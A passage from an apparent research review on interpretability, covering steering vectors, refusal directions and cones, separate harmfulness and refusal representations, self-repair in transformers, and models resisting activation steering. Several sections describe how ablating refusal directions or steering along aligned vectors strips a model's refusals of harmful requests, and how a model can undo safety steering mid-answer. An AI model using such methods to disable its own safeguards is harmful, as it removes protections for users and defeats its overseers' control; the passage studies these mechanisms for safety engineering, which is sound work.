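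They tried this on networks they had built by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Each network checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted duplicates. The test distinguished all six. The average similarity score was 0.43 between sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. Algorithms can therefore be alike to different degrees.

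Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for this task. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million, so Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study the small model to learn about the large one.

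Their definition works only once somebody has chosen a level of description. At the finest level, a network is equivalent only to an exact copy of itself, while at the coarsest, any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent. This is a formal version of Bechtel and Mundale's objection about grain, and the mathematics doesn't determine which level is correct. But an engineer has reason to prefer a level that distinguishes networks that would respond differently to the available edits.

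### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a claim that seems to threaten mechanism-level control more directly. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, they argue that a model's behavior is never enough to identify one steering vector as the direction for, say, politeness, because infinitely many other vectors have the same effect.

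Their proof uses the fact that a small push changes the model's logits in an approximately linear way:

change in logits ≈ αJv

J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives how much each logit changes per unit change in each activation. Its null space is the set of directions n for which Jn = 0. If n is in the null space, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v, and so does steering with v + 2n or v + 3n.

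The two-dimensional model from earlier sections gives a false account when the drive along w = (0.6, 0.8) is above 4. The direction n = (−0.8, 0.6) is in the null space, because w·n = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The vectors v = (1, 0) and v + n = (0.2, 0.6) are about 72° apart, but each raises the drive by 0.6 per unit of α. With α = −2, either one lowers the drive on (3, 4) from 5 to 3.8 and stops the false account.

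The argument is sound for this model, but it relies on a difference in the n component, which changes nothing downstream. That component is as irrelevant to the false account as a corkscrew's color is to pulling a cork. Removing it from both vectors leaves the same vector, (0.36, 0.48), which points along w. The infinitely many steering vectors therefore all work through one mechanism. Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that successful steering doesn't show that v itself represents politeness. They also accept that steering works, and call the limitation "representational, not functional".

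It is less clear that the proof applies to real language models, because J changes from prompt to prompt and n has to be in its null space every time. If the later layers read along (0.8, 0.6) on another prompt, adding n changes the drive by −0.28, so n is no longer idle. A real model may have few or no directions that are idle on every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they did not check whether this matches the null space of J. If they used one activation per prompt, the 200 activations could span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They would then have counted most of the space as null, even if later layers responded strongly to it.

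Their main experiment added random directions at right angles to v, but such directions aren't necessarily in the null space. In the two-dimensional model, (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0) but raises the drive by 0.8, more than v does. They steered a Llama model and a Qwen model on five traits and used classifiers to score the outputs. Adding the random direction changed the scores by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they treated as negligible. However, the added direction had a length of one, while v was a raw difference between average activations and may have been much longer.

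In a further test, they made the added direction as long as v and measured how far the logits moved:

| Trait | Qwen: steering with v | Qwen: adding the direction | Llama: steering with v | Llama: adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
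| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, the added direction moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering did. In Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as far, whereas an inert direction would not have moved them at all in either model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding the perpendicular direction did. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular direction moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. Simple geometry predicts a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moves the activation by one length of v. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, so replacing v with it moves the activation by about √2 lengths. The Qwen result is therefore what we would expect if the added directions were no more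 inert than any others. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so its added directions may have been somewhat less disruptive.

The added directions may still have changed something else without affecting politeness. The two vectors would then be interchangeable for controlling politeness but have different side effects, and an engineer would have good reason to prefer one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with a second vector, the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123° apart, yet the outputs' scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Both vectors may have worked through the same small shared component, or neither may have changed sentiment much. Comparing the two sets of steered outputs can't rule out the second explanation. A direction of greatest variation also has no natural sign, so unless researchers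 choose one, it is as likely to lower a trait as to raise it. If these vectors had strong effects, some should have pushed the wrong way and produced large differences, but none of the ten comparisons showed a large difference.

In one test, adding a perpendicular direction did make a substantial difference of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits. But their measure divides the difference by the spread of the scores, so extra noise would normally make the result smaller. A more direct test would compute J on many prompts, find directions in its null space on every prompt, and check whether adding them leaves the logits unchanged.

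### Which differences matter to an engineer

The clearest cases of multiple realization are the permutation networks with different sets of matrices and the hand-built networks that sort or count. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), networks that do modular addition also use different frequencies depending on their random starting weights. Deleting the circle for one frequency won't affect a network that never used it. In all these cases the mechanism differs between networks, so the edit has to differ too.

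There is less evidence here that a single network contains several complete mechanisms. The pizza network's circles are better described as parts of one mechanism than as backups for one another, because one circle alone got only a third of the sums right. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be true alternatives, depending on how much they overlap.

Other differences come from describing a network in too much detail or in two vocabularies. The AND and OR readings of one neuron differ only in vocabulary, as, for the most part, do the matrix and book-position accounts of the permutation networks. The number of neurons that share a computation matters to an engineer who deletes neurons, but it is too fine a detail for one who edits whole circles.

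The null-space directions and any useless neurons in the larger XOR circuits are idle, but an idle component can matter later. In Sager and colleagues' standard network, about 84 of the 256 neurons had such weak outgoing connections that they hardly affected the answers. When the researchers then trained this network on subtraction, it learned about twice as fast as the network that had spread addition over nearly all its neurons, largely by using those idle neurons.

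## How many directions govern one behavior in one model?

The small networks in the previous section each do one task, and researchers can check the mechanisms they find against the mathematics. A chatbot has many dispositions, and nobody knows in advance how it produces any of them. Researchers have studied refusal especially closely, partly because it is easy to elicit and count. Developers want to keep refusal, but studying how a model represents it gives evidence about how the model may represent dispositions they want to remove.

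### From one direction to a cone

In 2024, a single direction seemed to govern a model's refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction in the residual stream that refusal seemed to depend on. Removing this direction made the models refuse harmful requests far less often, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

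Arditi and colleagues described their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to find such directions. They also didn't know what each direction represented, which might be refusal, harm, danger, or something with no simple name. Directions other than the ones they found may also work.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They counted a direction as a refusal direction if it had two properties. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and deleting it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found whole regions of such directions, in the shape of a cone. A cone here is the set of all vectors

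r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular to one another, no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With three b's, the cone looks like the corner of a room, extended outward forever.

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones in all the models they tested, with up to five dimensions, although directions sampled from the higher-dimensional cones were less reliable. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension. They suggest that this is because larger models have longer activation vectors, which leave more room for perpendicular directions. Each vector has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

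### Many realizers or one?

The infinitely many directions in a cone don't show that refusal has infinitely many realizers, or even five. The two-dimensional model from earlier sections, which gives a false account whenever the drive along w = (0.6, 0.8) is above 4, also has a cone. Let b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). Adding any mixture of the two raises the drive, because both entries of w are positive. On the activation (3, 4), the drive is 5. Deleting b₁ lowers it to 3.2, deleting b₂ lowers it to 1.8, and deleting any direction between them leaves at most 3.2. Every direction in this cone therefore controls the false account on that input, but the model has only one mechanism for it, which reads the activation along w.

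Researchers looking for separate mechanisms need directions that work independently, and being perpendicular isn't enough. Deleting one of two perpendicular directions leaves the amount of the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers can turn one into the other. Suppose an activation has 4 units along r and 1 along v, and the next layer adds any amount of r above 2 to v, raising v to 3. If an engineer deletes r first, the layer adds nothing and v stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference in refusal directions, where deleting either of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers.

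They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, and let x₋λ be the activation at the same layer when the researchers delete λ throughout the run. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

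cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ) and cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ)

In other words, deleting one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other, even after all the intervening layers have acted.

The researchers found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this standard. Each further direction tended to have less effect on refusal, but in Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together had a larger effect than deleting one. They concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

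The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Representational independence means that deleting λ doesn't change the amount of μ, but later layers might still add the two together, as the two-dimensional model adds its coordinates to get a single drive. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimized all their directions to produce the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

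Deleting any single direction weakens refusal, so the results don't resemble Paterson's vial of two lethal poisons either. If refusal worked like that, a model would go on refusing after losing any one direction. Instead, each direction contributes part of what refusal needs, and removing one may be enough to stop it. This structure would help an engineer trying to stop a bad behavior, because interfering with one contribution might be enough. But it also makes refusal harder to protect, because there are more places where it can fail.

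### Eleven ways to decline

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked more directly for a shared component. They assembled 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some prompts were harmful, some were too incomplete to answer, some asked for things the model can't do, and some assumed the model had a body. They computed a refusal direction for each set. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

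Similarities around 0.5 are what we would expect if each direction were an equal mixture of a shared core and something of its own. Let c be the core and sᵢ the part specific to one kind of refusal, all of length one and perpendicular to one another:

vᵢ = √0.5 c + √0.5 sᵢ

The dot product of any two such directions is 0.5 (c·c) = 0.5, because all the other terms are zero. The nearly perpendicular pairs have dot products near 0 instead, so some kinds of refusal may have little of the core.

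Joad and colleagues tested steering on prompts chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how Gemma refused. With the direction for questions that presuppose a body, its refusals emphasized that it wasn't human. With the direction for incomplete requests, they were short expressions of confusion.

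Two directions can't differ much in their effects once a model refuses nearly everything, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a common mechanism. But Joad and colleagues saw broadly the same trade-off at lower steering strengths. A clear exception was a Qwen model, in which steering along the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates at about 50%, their starting level.

Ablation made the 11 kinds of refusal look less alike. With the direction for safety refusals deleted, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. This is compatible with the steering results, because a direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. Adding any of the 11 directions may supply enough of the shared core to trigger a refusal, while deleting one leaves intact other things that the remaining kinds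 depend on. Sparse autoencoders similarly showed a small set of features common to all kinds of refusal and a longer list that appeared in only one or a few.

Whether this counts as several realizers of one disposition depends on how we define the disposition. If refusal means declining to give harmful help, asking for a missing detail is a different disposition that shares some of the same mechanism. If refusal means declining for any reason, its realizers partly differ depending on the reason.

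### Judging harm and declining to help

Some of the directions may belong to successive stages of one process. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

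Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. Their forum post, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, describes one. They appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless request and had the model reply either "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

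A commenter on the post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction might work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. That would weaken half of their result, because the model would reply "No" whether or not its assessment of harm had changed. The other half, in which the model replies "Certainly", is stronger because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce that reply.

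If representing a request as harmful normally leads to refusal, harmfulness and refusal are successive steps in one causal process rather than two realizers of the same disposition. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can differ across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This suggests the kind of bottleneck interventionists look for, in which several representations of harm feed into a common refusal signal.

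The separation is also useful for safety. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its representation of harmfulness. A monitor can therefore read that representation and flag harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, their monitor for a Qwen2 model was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to couple the two directions, so that refusal follows more reliably from harmfulness.

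### Why steering vectors fail

For many other behaviors, researchers have trouble finding even one direction that works reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why, using 36 behaviors in Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model. Each behavior had its own set of two-choice questions. One set tested for a preference for immediate rewards, with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week.

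Braun ran the model on each training question twice, once with the answer that matched the behavior (y⁺) and once with the other answer (y⁻). The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question and N is the number of questions, usually 250. Braun then added s to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how much the model's preference shifted toward the matching answer. On some questions, the preference shifted the other way.

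Steering worked best on behaviors whose individual differences pointed in similar directions, which Braun measured as the average cosine similarity between each difference and s. Higher similarity predicted larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Steering also worked better when the activations for matching and non-matching answers were further apart along s, relative to their spread.

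Averaging the differences from several questions can produce a vector that represents none of them. If one question gives the difference (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0.2), their average is (0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to the first difference and nearly perpendicular to the second. Differences could disagree this way because the behavior has different mechanisms for different questions. They could also disagree because no straight line describes a single mechanism well, which is closer to Braun's own explanation, or because the questions don't all test the same thing.

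Part of the link between agreement and effect size is arithmetic. If every difference has length one, their average cosine similarity with s equals the length of s. Behaviors with low agreement therefore tend to have shorter steering vectors, and Braun usually added each vector at its original length. The shorter length could make the effects smaller even if the direction were right. Length doesn't so easily explain why steering backfired on more questions, which is the more worrying failure for someone who relies on steering for safety.

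Braun also built vectors for each behavior from seven styles of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, as we would expect from Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about non-identifiability. Changing the prompts didn't make the hard-to-steer behaviors easier to steer.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An interventionist would compare steering with methods that leave the choice of mechanism to the model or to the training process. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the models express a given concept in their answers, and the tests covered up to 500 concepts. The researchers also measured side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, math, social bias and safety.

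Any method of steering activations that expressed the concepts better than a good prompt also caused more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the expression of the concepts and the side effects. The table gives some results for the smaller model. The first three columns of numbers are changes on scales from 0 to 2, and the last is the share of the overall benefit that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

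| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Benefit kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Learned steering in all layers (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

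The supervised fine-tuning row covers 13 concepts and the other rows cover 50, so its results are less comparable with theirs. The method in the last row uses the same kind of vector as Braun's. Of the five methods, it had by far the smallest effect and reduced fluency the most.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced A-PSR in *Steer Like the LLM*, where they treated a prompt as a form of steering and studied how it changes a model's activations. They found that popular steering methods do not reproduce the effects of prompts. A-PSR still uses a learned direction, but it adjusts the steering strength at each token according to that token's activation, which brought steering closer to prompting. It fell short on complex instructions, which need changes that one direction can't represent.

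These results are about adding concepts to answers, which is easier than preventing a dangerous behavior. A prompt that reliably makes a model mention a topic may do little to stop it from deceiving users. Still, the comparison shows that an engineer can sometimes get more control with less damage by letting the model use its own mechanisms than by pushing on one chosen direction.

### One direction, many behaviors

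The side effects point to the reverse of multiple realizability, in which one representation contributes to several behaviors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits that were not explicitly about refusal, such as openness and sycophancy. Some vectors made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and others less willing. The meaning of the trait was a poor predictor of the effect. For example, steering toward coordinating with other AIs made the models refuse more.

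The geometry was a much better guide to a vector's effect on safety. Vectors weakened safety when they pointed partly against the refusal direction and strengthened it when they pointed partly along that direction. In the test condition with the clearest effects, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.92 to 0.95 in the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, but only 0.15 in the smallest, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the Qwen models, one vector that pointed along the refusal direction also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

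Li and colleagues removed that direction's component from the steering vectors, which should have made them harmless to safety if the overlap were the whole cause. In the five larger models, this reduced the effect on safety by only about 15% to 25% on average. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those in Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Under either explanation, a single direction can predict a side effect very well and still account for only a small part of it.

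Deleting a refusal direction also has side effects. Arditi and colleagues found that it barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and math, but consistently lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In the largest model of each family, the loss was between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points. They noted that some TruthfulQA categories, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. Models may therefore use some of the same representations to reject false beliefs as they do to refuse requests.

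The size of the loss depends on which direction is deleted. In seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, deleting a direction found by the original method lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while deleting one they had optimized to leave harmless answers unchanged lowered them by 3.1. So some of the damage came from the choice of direction and not from the loss of refusal, but choosing more carefully did not eliminate the damage.

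Superposition gives a general reason to expect such effects. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) add that several edits made at once may strengthen or cancel one another.

The relation between representations and behaviors is therefore many-to-many, and a single edit can leave much of an unwanted behavior's drive in place while also weakening a useful behavior. Suppose the two-dimensional model also has a useful behavior, such as warning users about errors, which depends on the drive along u = (0.8, 0.6). On the activation (3, 4), the drive toward a false account is 5 and the drive toward a warning is 4.8. Deleting r = (1, 0) lowers them to 3.2 and 2.4. The edit was meant to remove only the drive toward a false account, but it leaves 64% of that drive and halves the drive toward a warning.

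An engineer who knows both w and u can do better by pushing along n = (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to u and so does not affect the warnings. But because w and u point in nearly the same direction, each unit of this push lowers the drive toward a false account by only 0.28. Lowering it from 5 to 4 takes about 3.6 units, compared with 1 unit straight against w. The more closely the directions for two behaviors align, the further an engineer has to move the activations to change one behavior without the other, and the more likely the push is to disturb something else.

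## Do models compensate for what is removed?

Self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablated one, is one reason deleting a mechanism might seem to change nothing. How serious a problem this is for engineers depends on how much of what was lost the later components restore, and how they do it.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct next word. This is its direct effect: the amount the word's score would fall if we removed the component's output and held every other component at its normal output. The total effect is the amount the score falls when we remove the component and let later ones respond. If they now add 1.4 more than they did before, the score falls by only 0.6, and they have compensated for 1.4/2.0 = 70% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair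 as the difference between the two changes:

self-repair = (change in score) − (change in direct effect) = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

The same 70% self-repair can arise in two ways. In one, a backup component adds nothing in normal runs and 1.4 after the ablation. Together, the backup and the ablated component contribute 2.0 before the ablation and 1.4 after, so most of the support for the word survives. In the other, a later component normally subtracts 1.4, canceling part of what the ablated component adds, and stops subtracting when that component is removed. Together they contribute 0.6 before and nothing after. The direct effect, total effect and self-repair are identical in the two cases, even though the second has no backup.

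### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues found compensation in 2022 while tracing how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed much less replaced a large part of their effect.

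*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the backups were compensating, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. A test that only counted right answers might have missed the loss of the name movers, because the model usually produces the same word with a lead of 2.29 as with a lead of 2.57.

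Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on a different prompt, then compared the direct effects of all the later layers before and after the replacement. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

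That 70% mixes the two situations above. Part of it came from later attention layers that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's top prediction, and lowered it less once the ablated layer had stopped raising it. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of the response. So the figure doesn't mean that Chinchilla had a spare mechanism for 70% of its factual recall.

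Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such narrow tasks by ablating single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They found it for many heads in the later layers, but it was imperfect and very noisy. Later components might make up for almost all of a head's contribution on one token and hardly any on another, and sometimes the score of the correct word was higher than before the ablation.

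Some of this repair needs no response from any other component. Before a model computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that is left counts for more. If g is the old factor divided by the new one, then

change in score = (g − 1) × (old score) + g × (change in direct effect)

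If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a word whose score is 15, and ablating it gives a rescaling factor of g = 1.02, the word's score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the expected loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication.

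### Why compensation happens

Networks don't lose components in normal use, so their robustness to such damage is puzzling. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can cope. Rushing and Nanda suggested instead that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer makes changes that tend to improve it. On this view, several heads can copy a name, and the first to do so also leaves a signal that the name has been copied. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head copies the name. In support, they found that the backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the name-mover heads normally read. But they also reported that some basic components, such as the induction heads that continue repeated patterns, don't seem to have replacements.

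Newer work suggests that much of what looks like a reaction to damage was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that deleting a component can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore changed the signal by degrees. Their four models had to judge statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers turned these core neurons' signal from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its opposite (λ = −1) and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. The contributions closely followed straight lines:

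E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is zero, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. A backup that switches on only when the core fails would give a flat line with a bend. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights, because they push harder against the verdict the more the core supports it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at held-out strengths, and the network's weights alone predicted the ranking of coupling strengths fairly well.

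Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2's name circuit followed the same law, all with negative slopes. The backup heads' rise from 0.57 to 1.68 would fit a line with a slope of −1.11, but this is weak evidence because any two points fit a line. Gong and colleagues found stronger evidence when they removed one, two and then three name movers, and the backups contributed more each time.

A backup with a fixed coupling preserves as much of the behavior as one that switches on after a removal. The distinction between a backup and a brake is also not always sharp. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core signal in a Gemma model, one unit went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9. Still, fixed couplings would make compensation much more predictable, because engineers could look for it before deleting anything. The evidence so far comes mainly from one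 task, with the verdict read at a single token.

Neighboring layers also counteract one another when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output through much of the network tends to partly oppose the output of the layer before it. This tendency is absent at the start of training and develops during pretraining. When the researchers removed the earlier layer's output, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as what was removed, which looks like self-repair. They proposed, without testing it, that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context.

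Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested this proposal by replacing a layer's output with other vectors of the same length. If the cancellation depended on content, the next layer should have opposed a random vector much less. But in the six models with the clearest cancellation, 55% to 70% of it was damping that any random direction would receive. Another 26% to 41% applied to the kind of vector the previous layer usually writes, and at most 12% depended on what that layer had written for the particular token. The damping came mainly from the activation function, which lets many neurons that are nominally off pass on a small negative multiple of their input. Setting those values to zero in one MLP removed the damping.

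The result matters for steering because a layer that damps random directions will probably also damp a steering vector, even if it has no mechanism for detecting one. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this damping may be why researchers have sometimes had to amplify a feature to ten times its highest natural value.

The backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to disturbance in general. Gong and colleagues looked for them by measuring how much each head's importance grew after they removed the name movers. This method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, where guessing would score 0.5. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, it scored about 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports something similar in a vision model, where compensation depended on what the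 ablated block computed, not on the size of the change.

### Recovering in mid-answer

All the compensation described so far happens while a model computes a single token. In a long answer, a model can also recover after the edit has already changed some of the text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated topic at every token. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

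McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance and count it only when a model openly restarts its answer and the last attempt scores higher than the first. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3.8% of 4,877 steered runs, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 runs without steering. Llama-3.3-70B was the only large model tested, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. The measure also misses cases where a model returns to the topic without openly restarting.

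Telling the large model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its self-correction rate to 14.8%. The increase came almost entirely from more frequent restarts (31.7% of runs, up from 7.4%), and about half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but no higher rate of success.

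The researchers then looked for the mechanism. They took 26 sparse autoencoder features that behaved differently depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or the wrong one. Zeroing all 26 cut the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, a fall of about a quarter. On new prompts, it cut the rate by 30% to 45%. Zeroing random features with similar activity didn't lower the rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to the recovery, but most of it continued without them. Either the search missed much of the mechanism or the model has other ways to recover.

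McKenzie and colleagues tested separately whether the model notices the steering and whether it resists it. To test noticing, they took the off-topic openings that steering had produced and gave them to the same model, unsteered, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and the model needn't detect anything unusual in its own activations. In matched runs with steering, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and about half of its restarts succeeded, so steering, if anything, hindered recovery.

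Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Detecting the Disturbance*. When they injected a concept into the activations of a smaller Llama model and asked whether it had detected an injected thought, its answers seemed up to 97% accurate. But the same injections pushed it equally far toward "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did show some real sensitivity in harder tests, where it could tell which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, but only for injections in the early layers.

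McKenzie and colleagues tested resistance by comparing how well the steered model stayed on topic after different beginnings. Its text scored 8.7 with no prefix and 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as its own corrected text. The text it actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Any language model tends to continue recent on-topic words, so their presence accounts for roughly half of the improvement (21.7 of 45.8 points). The other half may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that counters the steering. It could also partly reflect selection, if the comparison used only restarts that had improved the answer, as the definition of steering resistance implies. In that case, the model's own text was selected for improvement, unlike the other continuations.

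Resistance of this kind could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo steering an engineer applies for safety. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering toward harmful content or honesty. In their experiments, the restart also depended on the model producing visibly irrelevant text. A steering vector that made a model slightly more honest might never produce an apparent mistake.

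### Judging importance by ablation

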